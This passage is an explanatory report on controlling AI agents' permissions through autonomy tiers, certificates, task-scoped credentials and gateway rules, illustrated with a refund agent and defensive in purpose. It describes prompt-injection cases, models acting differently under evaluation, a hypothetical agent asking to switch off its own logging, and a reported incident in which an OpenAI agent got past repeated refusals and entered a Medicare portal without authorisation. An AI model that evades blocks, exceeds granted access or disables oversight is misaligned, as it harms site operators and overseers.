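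The top tier has the opposite problem, because "full access" conflicts with least privilege. However reliable refund-agent-07 becomes, it doesn't need the payroll system. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* lists blanket access to every tool as a mistake. It also recommends human review for database writes, outgoing emails and payments, which T4 as described drops. A company can resolve the access conflict by reading "full access" as access to every tool on the agent's card. Dropping human review trades safety for speed, and whether to do so should depend on the tool. With a payment tool, an agent with a perfect record might be allowed to pay $45 alone but still need approval for $4,500.

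### Access for one task at a time

In *The Agent Access Model*, Matt Silverlock of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare proposes basing an agent's access on its task and largely ignoring its record. A person defines a template for each kind of task, listing the data and tools it needs. When a task starts, the agent gets a credential that covers only what the template lists and expires when the task ends.

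For the broken lamp, the refund agent might get ten minutes of access to read one order, track one parcel, refund up to $45 and email the address on that order. It would get the same access on its first day and after 10,000 good refunds. If it followed a hidden instruction to look up another customer, the call would fail at any tier.

Access can also shrink during a task but never grow. In Silverlock's example, a finance agent compares a payment company's report with two ledgers and posts a summary to colleagues. At the start, it can also open support cases with the payment company. Once it fetches the report, which counts as protected data, the system removes that access before the model sees the contents. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, but both the tool software and the network block the attempt.

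Amazon's design widens an agent's access after a long run of successes, whereas Silverlock's suggests removing permissions that the agent never used during those successes. Silverlock's design can also suggest adding a permission if tasks keep failing without it, but a person has to approve the change, and it applies only to later tasks.

Per-task access seems the better basis for choosing tools. It limits the damage from a single bad decision, and nobody has to predict from 50 actions how an agent will behave. But someone has to know in advance what a task needs, which is easy for refunds and hard for "find out why sales fell in Norway". Silverlock accepts that strict rules will also block harmless work, and he reports no results from using the architecture he presents. He also considers shared agents an unsolved problem when their users have different permissions.

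A task template also doesn't set how closely people should supervise the work, but an earned tier could. The template would give the refund agent its four tools for one order, and the tier would determine whether an employee approves the payment first, sees it afterwards or only checks a sample of the log. This would keep agency and autonomy separate, as Feng and colleagues suggest, and it resembles Utah's arrangement.

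### What an approval is worth

T2 depends on people reading what they approve, so it is vulnerable to the reflexive approvals NIST warns about. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two systems, one that sends a reviewer five requests a day and one that sends five hundred. The reviewer in the second system may approve a malicious action around the three-hundredth request, even though that system looks safer.

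Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the best evidence on how often people fail to refuse dangerous requests from an agent. The company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with its agent and replaced one permission request per session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

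The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee paying out the shop's money. Anthropic was also explaining why it had made the automatic check the default. But real use shows a similar pattern, with users of the coding agent approving 97% of its permission requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed reviewers of agent-written code and found that 65% of those whose approval rate changed noticeably became more lenient.

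In the Amazon design, an employee who carelessly approves bad refunds also makes the agent look ready for less supervision, because rejections lower its score. Suppose a fifth of the refund agent's proposals are bad. An employee who catches all of them rejects 20% of proposals, which caps the agent's total score at 96. An employee who catches only 13.6% of them, like Anthropic's testers, rejects under 3% of proposals, which raises the cap to about 99.5.

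People may pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. NIST mentions approved "flight plans", where a person approves a course of action once and the agent doesn't ask about each step. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but people do seem to read them. For routine refunds, the shop could have employees approve the rules and the $100 ceiling once, and have the agent ask only about refunds that fall outside them. It could also occasionally insert a request that an employee should refuse, and leave the agent at T2 if the employee approves it.

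## Certificates and evidence that a tier depends on

Amazon's design sets an agent's tier from its last 50 actions but doesn't specify whether a new version of the agent keeps that tier. A certificate can settle this because it ties a result to the version that someone checked. It can also be based on evidence that an agent's own log rarely contains, such as how the agent responds when a tester tries to trick it.

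### What a certification entry needs

Suppose the shop's registry describes refund-agent-07 as "certified, September 2026". The head of support wants to know whether he can raise the refund ceiling to $500, but he can't tell from the entry who certified the agent, whether the test included refunds of that size, or whether the developer has rewritten the prompt since. The invented entry below would give him this information.

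| Part | Entry for refund-agent-07 | What the shop can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A named testing firm and its public key | Whether it trusts the firm, and whether the certificate is genuine |
| Version | Release 4.2: the prompt, four tools, Claude Fable 5 and the fallback Claude Opus 4.8 | Whether the firm tested the agent that is running today |
| Scope | Complaints in English, refunds up to $100, the returns rules of August 2026 | Whether a new use falls outside the test |
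| Evidence | 300 past complaints with known answers, 291 settled correctly on 1 September; full results on file | How well the agent did, and on what |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027, or any earlier change of version | When to order a new test |
| Withdrawal | A status list that the gateway reads before each refund | Whether the firm still stands by the result |

The version is probably the easiest part to get wrong, because an agent's prompt, tools and models can each change separately. The shop could calculate a fingerprint (a short code that changes if any character of the input changes) from the prompt, tool definitions and model names, and the gateway could compare it with the fingerprint in the certificate. This would catch even a one-word edit to the prompt, but not a change that a provider makes under the same model name, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's classifiers.

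Withdrawal needs its own line in the record because a certificate can prove unreliable before it expires. The testing firm may discover in November that a tenth of its "known answers" were wrong. If it only posts a notice on its website, the agent will keep paying refunds until somebody at the shop happens to read it.

### Several signers for one agent

One auditor is unlikely to be good at testing software security, financial compliance and reliability. *AgentFacts* (Grogan, 2025) therefore proposes a record whose sections different organisations can sign. In its example, a financial company hires an agent to prepare regulatory reports. A compliance consultancy, a cybersecurity firm and the agent's provider have all signed the agent's record. Each signature shows who signed, when, which sections it covers and how confident the signer is. By contrast, the signature on an A2A card covers the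 whole card and normally comes from the agent's own publisher.

The buyer sets rules for which signatures to accept. It might require at least two, list the firms it trusts on security, and set a minimum confidence. Its software then looks for an acceptable signature on each section that matters, verifies it, and checks whether the section has expired or the signer has revoked the signature. Sections expire separately, so an outdated speed figure doesn't void the security check. Speed figures may need refreshing every few minutes, while a compliance certificate can last for months.

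Each signer of an AgentFacts record uses its own confidence scale, so 90% from one firm may mean less than 80% from another. The record's main version field holds the version of the AgentFacts format. A separate field holds the model's version, but there is no field for the agent's prompt, so the shop would have to add one as a custom entry.

The developer can also choose which firms to approach, and might prefer a lenient one. Grogan expects competition to prevent this, since a firm known for careless checks would lose business. But competition takes time to work, and a developer may not mind a careless check. The buyer's own list of trusted firms seems a stronger protection. The finance agent is only an illustration, and Grogan reports no trial of the format.

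### How a withdrawal reaches the caller

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, including Grogan, 2025) adds a directory for finding such records, called the NANDA index. Each entry is at most 120 bytes and mainly points to the agent's AgentFacts record. The claims in that record are verifiable credentials, a World Wide Web Consortium format for signed statements. An issuer can withdraw a claim by changing its status on a published list, without editing the directory.

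The design also uses credentials that last less than five minutes, so an issuer can end a claim by not renewing it. This would fix a weakness in AgentFacts, which lets software rely on stored signatures when it can't reach the signer. That rule keeps work going during an outage, but an attacker who blocks the connection could use it to keep a withdrawn certificate working. A five-minute credential would expire even if the connection were blocked. But honest agents would also lose their credentials if the issuer's server went down for five minutes.

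Raskar and colleagues say the design guarantees that a claim can be withdrawn in under a second. A caller gets that speed only if it checks the status list on every call. If the shop stores a credential and reuses it without checking, it may accept a withdrawn claim for the rest of the five minutes. A caller can also require more than one opinion, for example by accepting only claims that at least two independent auditors support.

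Short-lived credentials can make old evidence look new. An issuer that tested the refund agent once, in September 2026, could renew the agent's credential every five minutes for two years. The card therefore needs both the test date and the credential's expiry date.

### A ceiling on autonomy

AgentFacts has a field that describes an agent as "ambient", "supervised" or "autonomous", but the field doesn't limit the agent's autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that sets the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent may run. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a company.

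The developer gives the issuer a private working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent acts at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer then runs its own tests in private. If the results support the case, the issuer certifies the agent for one combination of model, prompts, tools and working environment. Otherwise, it asks for a revised agent or a revised case.

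Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by measuring how much help it needs. The tester sets a pass mark and first runs the agent with no help. If it passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, a person approves or rejects its actions, as at level 4, and then gives more help in each round until the agent passes. For example, if the pass mark is 95%, and the refund agent settles 88% of complaints correctly alone and 96% with an employee approving its decisions, the test puts it at level 4.

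This test doesn't fit the certificate well. With a pass mark of 85%, the same agent would be at level 5. A better model could also raise the agent's level, even if the shop still requires it to ask before every large refund. The test mostly measures competence, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate from autonomy. A reckless agent that never asks for approval and gets half its refunds wrong would fail the first round and so not be classed as level 5, even though nobody is supervising it.

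To test the ceiling, a tester would try to push the agent past its stopping points. They could leave a request for approval unanswered all day, or have a customer write that the manager has already agreed. Even a long run of correct stops would leave some doubt, so the shop can do better by enforcing fixed limits, such as $100, at the gateway. The certificate is more useful for limits that can't be written as a gateway rule, such as "ask an employee when a case is unusual". Feng and colleagues report no trial of the certificates or the test.

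### When the evidence stops applying

Evidence can suddenly stop applying even though the agent hasn't changed. The refund agent passed its test under the August returns rules. If the shop extends its returns period for Christmas, the test result is still genuine and the certificate doesn't expire until March, but nobody has tested the agent on the new rules.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, builds a permission system around this difference between valid evidence and applicable evidence. Evidence that is both valid and applicable supports claims, such as that the model is reliable. A policy then turns these claims into limits on the agent. The limits can't exceed a ceiling that the person or organisation behind the agent has declared.

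Those limits include a list of permitted actions and, separately, one of five levels of independence in carrying them out.

| Level | What the agent may do | The refund agent, with refunds on its list |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Only observe | Receives complaints and does nothing with them |
| A1 | Analyse, recommend and propose | Drafts a refund for someone else to pay |
| A2 | Act once a person approves | Pays after an employee agrees |
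| A3 | Act alone within set limits | Pays refunds up to $100 |
| A4 | Also delegate limited authority to other agents | Passes some refunds to a second agent |

Moving the agent from A3 to A1 stops it from paying refunds, though refunds stay on its list. Moving it back to A3 doesn't let it change customers' bank details, because that action was never on the list.

Shajari tested the system with a trading agent. The evidence for the agent's reliability assumed a particular model, price data no more than 30 seconds old, and a normal or mildly unsettled market. Shajari then switched the market to a state the evidence didn't cover.

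| | Normal market | Unfamiliar market |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Valid, and applies | Valid, but doesn't apply |
| Independence | A3 | A1 |
| Largest order | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Trading with real money | Allowed | Not allowed |

The declared ceiling was $30,000 throughout. In the unfamiliar market, the agent could still analyse shares and propose practice orders for a person to approve. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its earlier authority without a new test. A card that lists a certificate only as valid, expired or withdrawn cannot record this episode, so it needs a fourth state for evidence that is valid but doesn't currently apply.

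The new limits depend on the policy as well as the lapse. Under a more tolerant policy, the same loss of evidence left the agent at A3 with access to real money and a $5,000 limit. Two companies could therefore hold identical certificates for the same agent and give it different tiers.

Withdrawing a certificate may also fail to stop actions that are already approved and waiting in the queue. An employee might approve a refund on Friday, the issuer might withdraw the certificate on Saturday, and the payment might still go out on Monday. Shajari's system numbers each version of an agent's authority and records the number with every approved action. When the authority changes, the number goes up, and the gateway rejects actions with the old number. In the test, the gateway stopped an outdated order before it reached the simulated broker.

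All 48 tests with the trading rules passed, as did 25 tests of the core software. In one test, replacing the agent's model reduced its authority, and in another, changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. Shajari developed the method, the software and the tests, so the results show only that the program follows its rules, not whether the rules make trading safer. The tests fed each change directly into the system. In practice, a monitor has to detect the change first, and until it does, the agent keeps its old authority. A real broker could also accept an order after the last check but before the agent's authority is withdrawn.

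Automatic cuts to an agent's autonomy give attackers a new target. A rival could flood the shop with strange complaints during its busiest week, so that the agent looks unreliable and every refund has to wait for an employee. Shajari suggests acting at once on clear signs of tampering but seeking confirmation when the evidence is ambiguous. The tests didn't cover such attacks.

### Evidence gates for coding agents

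When a refund agent marks a complaint as resolved, it is only making a claim, which the payment system's confirmation proves. Coding agents make similar claims when they mark a task complete. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar (2026), who both work at Intel, propose five levels of autonomy for coding agents. Each level has a gate, which is the evidence an agent needs before it gets that level for a particular class of task.

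| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | Make every change themselves | None |
| L1 | Edit files | Approve its steps | A log that separates attempted edits from successful ones; the rate of unchecked work, shown to the person who takes over |
| L2 | Finish work without approval at each step | Review only unproven or disputed results | Proof or a warning flag for every claim of completion; a rate of unchecked work within the target; no leaked passwords or keys |
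| L3 | Run sessions and agents that build on each other's work | Audit samples | The exact file version behind every handover; proof for at least 95% of completion claims on a set of reference tasks; alerts for disputed claims |
| L4 | Merge and release code within a policy | Set the policy and review audits | A signed record of origin for every output; completed work that passes independent tests; a log that auditors can replay; automatic loss of the level if results worsen |

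An agent drops to a lower level automatically if repeated test runs or evidence from live work push one of these measures past its threshold. Khan and Kumar give the example of an agent that hands back more unchecked work after a model upgrade. An agent that leaks a password fails the L2 gate however good its code is, whereas under Amazon's weighted score, high marks elsewhere can hide one weak result.

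To see how far current agents are from these gates, Khan and Kumar examined 45 sessions of one developer's real work with a coding agent, Copilot in VS Code, from April to October 2026. The agent marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files, but it ran a check between the edit and the claim for only 136 of them (42.2%). They propose 95% for L3.

They also looked at 893 exchanges in which the agent edited code. Their software labelled 224 of these (25.1%) as ending with no check after the last edit. To correct for labelling errors, one author inspected 30 exchanges with each label. Of the 30 "unchecked" labels, 25 were right, and of the 30 "checked" labels, 1 was wrong. At those rates, about 187 of the 224 exchanges and about 22 of the other 669 were unchecked, for a total of 209 (23.4%). Because the samples were small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 17.1% to 35.7%.

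The requirement to trace handovers also comes from this data. Khan and Kumar found 24 pairs of sessions in which one session reused files that the other had changed. A rule that links sessions less than ten minutes apart found only 6 of these pairs, because the median gap between writing a file and reading it in another session was almost nine days.

A "check" in these figures means only that the agent ran something relevant after its last edit. Most often it ran the program it had just changed, and formal tests made up 4.5% of checks. The prototype doesn't record whether a check passed, so it counts a failed test as proof. An L2 gate built on it today could let through code that failed the agent's own test.

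No agent has yet gone through the gates. Khan and Kumar still have to add pass-or-fail results, a set of reference tasks, and the software that would enforce decisions. They consider the prototype ready for L1. The reference set will have to be fairly large, because by the formula used for Utah's pilots, an agent would need 59 proven claims with no failures to show that its true success rate is at least 95%.

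Protection against tampering is one part that already works. Each entry in the log includes a code calculated from the entry before it, and when Khan and Kumar altered one entry in the middle, their software detected the change. Someone who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate all the later codes, so an issuer that relies on such a log should keep its own copy of the latest code.

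### Certifying an agent that keeps changing

A developer can change an agent faster than an issuer can test it. If she edits the refund agent's prompt every two weeks and each new test takes a week, the agent spends half its time without a valid certificate. Feng and colleagues reply that renewal can be quicker when a change is minor. But somebody has to decide which changes are minor, and the developer has a reason to classify too many that way. Adding "be kind to loyal customers" to the prompt is a tiny edit that could noticeably increase the number of undeserved refunds.

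Shajari offers a more flexible answer for agents that change themselves by updating their memory or learning new skills. After such a change, a company can limit the agent to suggestions until someone tests it again, let it keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or let it keep them all if the original test covered changes of that type. For example, a change to how the refund agent words its emails needn't affect its permission to look up orders. This saves a lot of retesting, but someone must list in advance what each piece of evidence depends on. If nobody listed the returns rules, the Christmas extension would not affect the agent's authority. Shajari tested this approach with a replaced model but not with an agent that learns.

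Khan and Kumar want to run old and new versions of an agent on the same tasks and compare the results. If the company repeats the tasks regularly, this would catch some changes that nobody thought to list, including changes that a model's provider makes without announcing them. So far they have replayed only the log of past work, which shows that their software reads the log the same way twice.

The shop could use its own release test, like Amazon's, for small changes such as prompt edits, and send larger ones, such as a new model or tool, back to the issuer. An employee would approve each refund until the issuer had finished.

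### Conduct in tests and in use

An agent may also behave differently during tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that one model often considered that it might be under evaluation. If such a model is more careful in tests than in deployment, its certificate could be genuine, current and within scope, and still mislead the company that relies on it.

None of the four proposals solves this. AgentFacts can show who ran a test, but not whether the agent recognised it as one. The private tests that Feng and colleagues suggest stop a developer from preparing an agent for the exact questions, though the agent might still realise it is being tested. Shajari acknowledges that the system doesn't account for the problem. A later version might require evidence that a test resembles real use and widen an agent's authority in stages as the tests become more realistic.

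Khan and Kumar partly avoid this problem because their figures come from ordinary work, where there was no test to recognise. Such evidence is more convincing, but it is available only after the agent has permission to do the work. The L3 gate also relies on reference tasks, which an agent might recognise as a test.

The gateway enforces the $100 ceiling regardless of how the agent behaves, so the shop can keep the ceiling whatever the certificate shows. It can use the certificate only to decide how many of the smaller refunds an employee needs to see.

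## A combined card and permission rule, tested on an example

The shop now has a $100 ceiling, a certificate, a risk tier and a log for its refund agent, each taken from a different design. It has to put them in one record and write a rule for reading that record before the gateway can use them to decide on a refund.

### Where each entry comes from

The shop can also borrow from *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. Staff of Google, Amazon, IBM and Meta contributed to it. The paper's registry stores an agent's identifier and version, the credentials it may run under, its lifecycle state, its owner and contact details, and its capability and risk tiers.

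The table below sorts the designs by who or what supplies each entry. Credo AI's card comes from Elsayed and Jones, and the AGENT-O vocabulary comes from Li and Tao.

| Fields | People declare it | Software collects it | An outsider checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A2A (company name only, optional); Microsoft (sponsor); Credo AI; Coalition for Secure AI | Microsoft (technical owner) | None |
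| Scope | A2A (advertised skills); Microsoft; AGENT-O (including ruled-out uses) | Credo AI (tools and permissions) | Utah (drug list) |
| Model route | AGENT-O; AgentFacts (model version only) | Microsoft (models called, on some platforms) | Feng and colleagues (the certified model) |
| Guardrails | AGENT-O; Microsoft (policies) | Microsoft (risk flags) | AgentFacts (security review) |
| Telemetry | AGENT-O (records of runs) | Microsoft; Coalition for Secure AI | None |
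| Certification state | AGENT-O (who assessed the agent, on what evidence) | Khan and Kumar (evidence from logs) | AgentFacts; Raskar and colleagues |
| Autonomy tier | Credo AI; ExxonMobil | Amazon; Khan and Kumar | Feng and colleagues; Utah |

Some of these are proposals that nobody has used, including Credo AI's automatic collection and the certificate from Feng and colleagues. AgentFacts could in principle add to the last column, since outside organisations can sign sections of its record.

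None of these card designs requires an owner field, though it is probably the easiest field for an outsider to check, because an auditor can phone the person named and ask.

The designs differ just as much in what a tier does.

| Design | What sets the tier | What the tier changes |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, from Liu and colleagues | The highest of twelve risk scores, or the autonomy level | Audits, monitoring and other controls, but no particular tool |
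| ExxonMobil | Reviewers, below a ceiling set by capability | Approval, and whether the system may act at all |
| Utah's pilot with Nolla | The state, once the AI meets its benchmarks | Approval and later review |
| Amazon | A score over the last 50 actions | Tools and approval |
| Shajari | Whether the evidence still applies | Approval and spending limits |
| Khan and Kumar | Evidence gates | Tools and approval |
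| Feng and colleagues' certificate | An outside issuer | The most autonomy the agent may have |

The rule below follows Utah. The agent has the same tools at every tier, and the tier determines only which calls a person must approve.

### A card for the refund agent

The card combines the designs above. It is not a standard, no organisation has adopted or tried it, and its values are invented. Its tiers are the five autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues.

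The gateway and the policy service need these fields to decide whether a call may go ahead:

| Field | Value | Who may change it | What reads it | If it is empty or out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | refund-agent-07 | Nobody | Gateway | Every call fails |
| Status | Active | Sponsor or owner | Policy service, at every call | Every call fails |
| Sponsor | Head of customer support | His manager | Policy service | The agent counts as tier 1 |
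| Release | 4.2, with a fingerprint of the prompt, tools and model names | Release software, after a test | Gateway | The agent counts as tier 1 |
| Tools and limits | Order lookup, parcel tracking, refund, email; only the order on the case; one refund per order; $100 alone, $5,000 with approval | Sponsor and finance together | Policy service | A tool that isn't listed fails |
| Model route | Claude Fable 5; fallback Claude Opus 4.8, with approval for every refund | Owner proposes, sponsor agrees | Policy service | Refunds wait for approval |
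| Guardrail | Complaint screen, version 3 | Security staff | Gateway | Refunds and emails wait |
| Logging | On, to the shop's own store | Security staff | Gateway | Refunds and emails wait |
| Approved tier | 4 | Sponsor | Policy service | Counts as tier 1 |
| Certified tier | 4, for refunds up to $100 under the August returns rules, until 1 March 2027 | The testing firm | Policy service, with the firm's status list | Counts as tier 1 |

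The shop needs the remaining fields for audits and investigations:

| Field | Value | Who may change it | Who or what reads it | If it is empty or out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical owner | The developer | Sponsor | On-call system | Alerts go to the sponsor |
| Purpose | Settling complaints; never disputes that involve lawyers | Sponsor | Auditors | The sponsor gets a reminder |
| Risk tier | ARC Tier 3, with all twelve scores | Risk staff | Audit planners | The agent goes to the top of the audit list |
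| Log details | Version of the log format; two years in the shop's store, 30 days at Anthropic | Security staff | Investigators | Security staff get a reminder |
| Test evidence | 291 of 300 past complaints settled correctly | The testing firm | Auditors | The shop asks the firm for it |
| Earlier cards | Every version since launch | Nobody | Auditors | Security staff investigate the gap |

The split matters because an outdated risk score shouldn't leave a customer without a refund on a Saturday. If every empty field stopped the agent, employees would soon type "n/a" into all of them. But every field in the first table must be able to slow the agent down, or nobody will have a reason to keep it current.

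The agent can't change any field, and the developer can't raise the approved tier, since she may want the agent to look successful. The sponsor field counts as empty once the sponsor leaves. If the head of support leaves and nobody replaces him, employees have to approve every refund, and they will probably complain until the shop names a successor.

Logging is in the first table because an investigator can't reconstruct a payment that nobody recorded. The gateway records each refund before forwarding it, and holds the refund if it can't write the record.

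In most cases an outdated field moves the agent to tier 1, where an employee approves each refund and email. This follows the Coalition for Secure AI, which wants the gateways of highly capable agents to refuse calls when a check breaks down but also to have a safe way to continue, such as human approval. The coalition is stricter about models. Its example policy immediately blocks an agent from high-impact actions if the agent can't show a valid signed record of its model, and the system starts to revoke the agent's identity. The shop can be less strict because a person sees every refund at tier 1.

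The model route could still go out of date without anyone at the shop noticing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that model developers signal material changes, such as fine-tuning, so that agents built on the model are checked again. If providers sent these signals in machine-readable form, the registry could mark the certificate as out of date the same day. Until they do, the shop depends on repeating its own tests.

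### The rule

A call passes only if the card is current, the tool and its inputs are in scope, and the agent's effective tier is high enough for that call, with a person's approval where the card requires it. The effective tier is the lowest of the tiers that apply:

effective tier = min(approved tier, certified tier, tier of every other agent in the chain)

The last part extends Amazon's rule for delegated work. An agent with no known tier, such as the courier's, counts as tier 1.

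| Call | Tier needed to act alone | Tier needed with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order on the case | 1 | Approval not needed |
| Refund up to $100 | 4 | 1 |
| Refund from $100 to $5,000 | No tier is enough | 1 |
| Email the address on the order | 4 | 1 |
| Change the agent's own logging | No tier is enough | No tier is enough |

The minimum only makes sense if all the tiers are on the same scale. The Coalition for Secure AI's scale runs from L0 to L5 and places an invoice agent that pays small sums by itself at L3, "semi-autonomous". On the scale from Feng and colleagues, the same agent would probably be at level 4, because it works alone and stops only for larger payments. If a testing firm certified the refund agent at L3 and someone typed "3" into the card, employees would needlessly have to approve every $40 refund. The opposite mistake, recording too high a level, would be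 more dangerous. The registry should store the name of the scale with the number, and a person should do the conversion.

### Four requests

An employee hands the agent a complaint about a broken lamp. The card is current, the agent runs on Claude Fable 5, and no other agent is involved, so the effective tier for small refunds is min(4, 4) = 4.

Reading the order needs only tier 1, so the call passes. It would still pass if the certificate had expired, because looking up an order changes nothing. The scope check limits this call more than the tier does, because it blocks requests for any other customer's order at every tier.

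**Refund $40.** The order number matches the case, nobody has refunded this order before, and the sum is below $100. The call needs tier 4 and the agent has tier 4, so the money goes out without anyone looking at it. Several small changes would send the same $40 to an employee first:

| What changes | Effective tier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A chat agent at tier 2 passes on the complaint | min(4, 4, 2) = 2 | Waits for approval |
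| The shop extends its returns period for Christmas | min(4, 1) = 1 | Waits for approval |
| The developer edits one word of the prompt | 1, until the new release passes its test and the firm certifies it | Waits for approval |
| Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5 | 4 | Waits, because the card requires approval on the fallback |

Sending refunds to employees for approval is safe but can take a lot of their time. Suppose the shop pays 300 small refunds a day and each approval takes two minutes. On the day after the certificate expires, employees would have ten hours of extra work, and they would be tempted to approve refunds without reading them. The shop should order the next test several weeks before the certificate expires rather than rely on employees to handle the extra approvals.

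A customer wants a **$4,000 refund** for a sofa and two armchairs. The certificate covers refunds only up to $100, so for this call the certified tier counts as 1 and the effective tier is 1. An employee must approve this refund whatever the agent's tier, and with that approval tier 1 is enough. The gateway holds the call and shows the employee the order, the delivery record and the original complaint, because the agent's summary could repeat a customer's lie. The agent can use the approval only for this order and amount.

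The limit of one refund per order stops the agent from splitting the $4,000 into forty refunds of $100.

**Change its own logging.** The model outputs a request to switch off detailed log records because logging is slowing it down. The gateway blocks the request, and would do so even at tier 5 with an employee's approval. The shop relies on the log to check everything else the agent does, so one change could hide any number of bad refunds. If the logging does need changing, someone on the security staff makes the change under their own name.

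The refund agent could get around a refusal at the gateway by asking the shop's IT agent for help, if the IT agent has permission to edit logging settings. The minimum tier doesn't stop this if both agents are at tier 4, but the World Economic Forum's rule on delegated calls does, because the refund agent has no permission of its own to edit those settings. An agent that can run commands on its own server could also edit the settings file directly, so the log store should be on a machine that it can't reach.

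### NVIDIA's three layers

NVIDIA has a different model for access to company tools, in which three independent layers must all allow an action. The destination must be on the list of network locations the agent can reach. The agent must have valid credentials for the service, with a limited scope. And the agent must have permission for that category of action on that service.

The combined rule deals mainly with the last of these. It assumes that every refund goes through the gateway, which the network layer would guarantee. If the payment system accepts connections only from the gateway, a stolen payment key is much less useful. NVIDIA also keeps keys out of the agent. A separate program holds them and makes the call, so the agent can't leak them. The shop should adopt both measures.

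NVIDIA's model sets a baseline for each kind of service, with no certificate or earned tier. For email, an agent may search, read and draft, but a person reviews each message before it goes out. For databases and ticketing systems, a person reviews each change. Writing anything, or working with untrusted data, must always trigger human review.

By that standard the combined rule is too loose. A customer's complaint is untrusted text and a refund is a change, so an employee would have to review the $40 refund however good the agent's certificate was. The shop assumes that a $100 limit, one refund per order and a test on 300 past cases are a good enough substitute for that review. For broken lamps that seems reasonable, since a single mistake can cost at most $100. For a tool that changes suppliers' bank details, NVIDIA's baseline would be the better choice. Applied strictly, though, the baseline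 could require review even of an order lookup prompted by a complaint, which would leave little for the agent to do alone.

The Coalition for Secure AI falls somewhere between the two. In its example, the invoice agent may make a payment if the agent and the employee behind it both have the right role, the sum is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and the current risk score is below 70. Checking the employee's role would improve the shop's rule. If a trainee who isn't allowed to issue refunds hands a case to the agent, the agent shouldn't be able to issue one either.

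The shop also has to decide where to keep the list of tools. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for networks of agents, a central registry signs a credential, also called an Agent Identity Card, that contains the agent's identifier, its public key and the largest set of permissions it may ever use. Someone who tampered with the shop's policy could not then give the agent permissions beyond that maximum. However, the identifier is derived from the developer, the code package and the place where the agent runs, so a new code package would presumably mean a new identifier. That would make it harder to follow one agent through its log over several years. The shop could keep refund-agent-07 as the permanent name and put the signed maximum in each short-lived credential.

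### The Medicare portal breach

The shop controls both the agent and the gateway, but the Australian government controlled neither when an OpenAI agent got into a website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

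Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal agent, asked to research medical spending, fails to get non-public data from one health agency, then gets into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of test and training runs | 54 |
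| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Government staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials hear of it | 92 |

People still disagree about what the agent did. OpenAI's email said the model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without a password. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that the site's archived code sent visitors to a guest page that needed no login, so the agent may not have had to break in. Three days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that its models had accessed government websites in ways they weren't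 authorised to. The email also said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached any credentials, but iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* reports that it did.

If OpenAI had attached a signed identity card to each of the agent's requests, the portal's operator could have learned that the visitor was an AI agent researching medical spending, that OpenAI was running it internally without the safeguards of its public models, and whom to call at five in the morning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists three uses for such an identifier: checking who is calling, tracing actions to an agent afterwards, and stepping in when something goes wrong. The card would have supported all three. The operator could have turned the agent away, or found OpenAI's name beside the strange requests in June.

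But somebody at the portal would have had to check the card. The site signed every visitor in as a guest, so its software didn't need to request one. A card also wouldn't have repaired the server. An agent that omits its card looks like any other visitor, and the agents a site most needs to identify are the least likely to present a truthful one.

The card would also have done little about the delay. It gives the operator a contact at OpenAI, but here OpenAI had to reach the operator. OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording the incident before it wrote to a public inbox. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. It recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of such incidents within a set time.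 The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report them "rapidly", according to Information Age. A legal duty to report would address the delay much more directly than an identity card.

OpenAI would have had to enforce the permission rule, and the rule might well have failed too. An agent that researches medical spending has a good reason to visit a site with Medicare statistics, so the site would probably have been in scope. If the email is right, the agent then sent its instructions through the same page that ordinary visitors use for queries. A gateway that checks only the tool and the address would allow those instructions as it would an ordinary query.

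A limit on behaviour would have been more likely to work. Martin reports Albanese as saying that the agent got around blocks that had repeatedly refused its requests, and it had already failed at another health agency that morning. A gateway that paused any agent after, say, five refusals from outside sites might have stopped this one before it reached the portal, or at least alerted someone at OpenAI in June. It would also have interrupted a lot of harmless research, because websites often refuse automated visitors.

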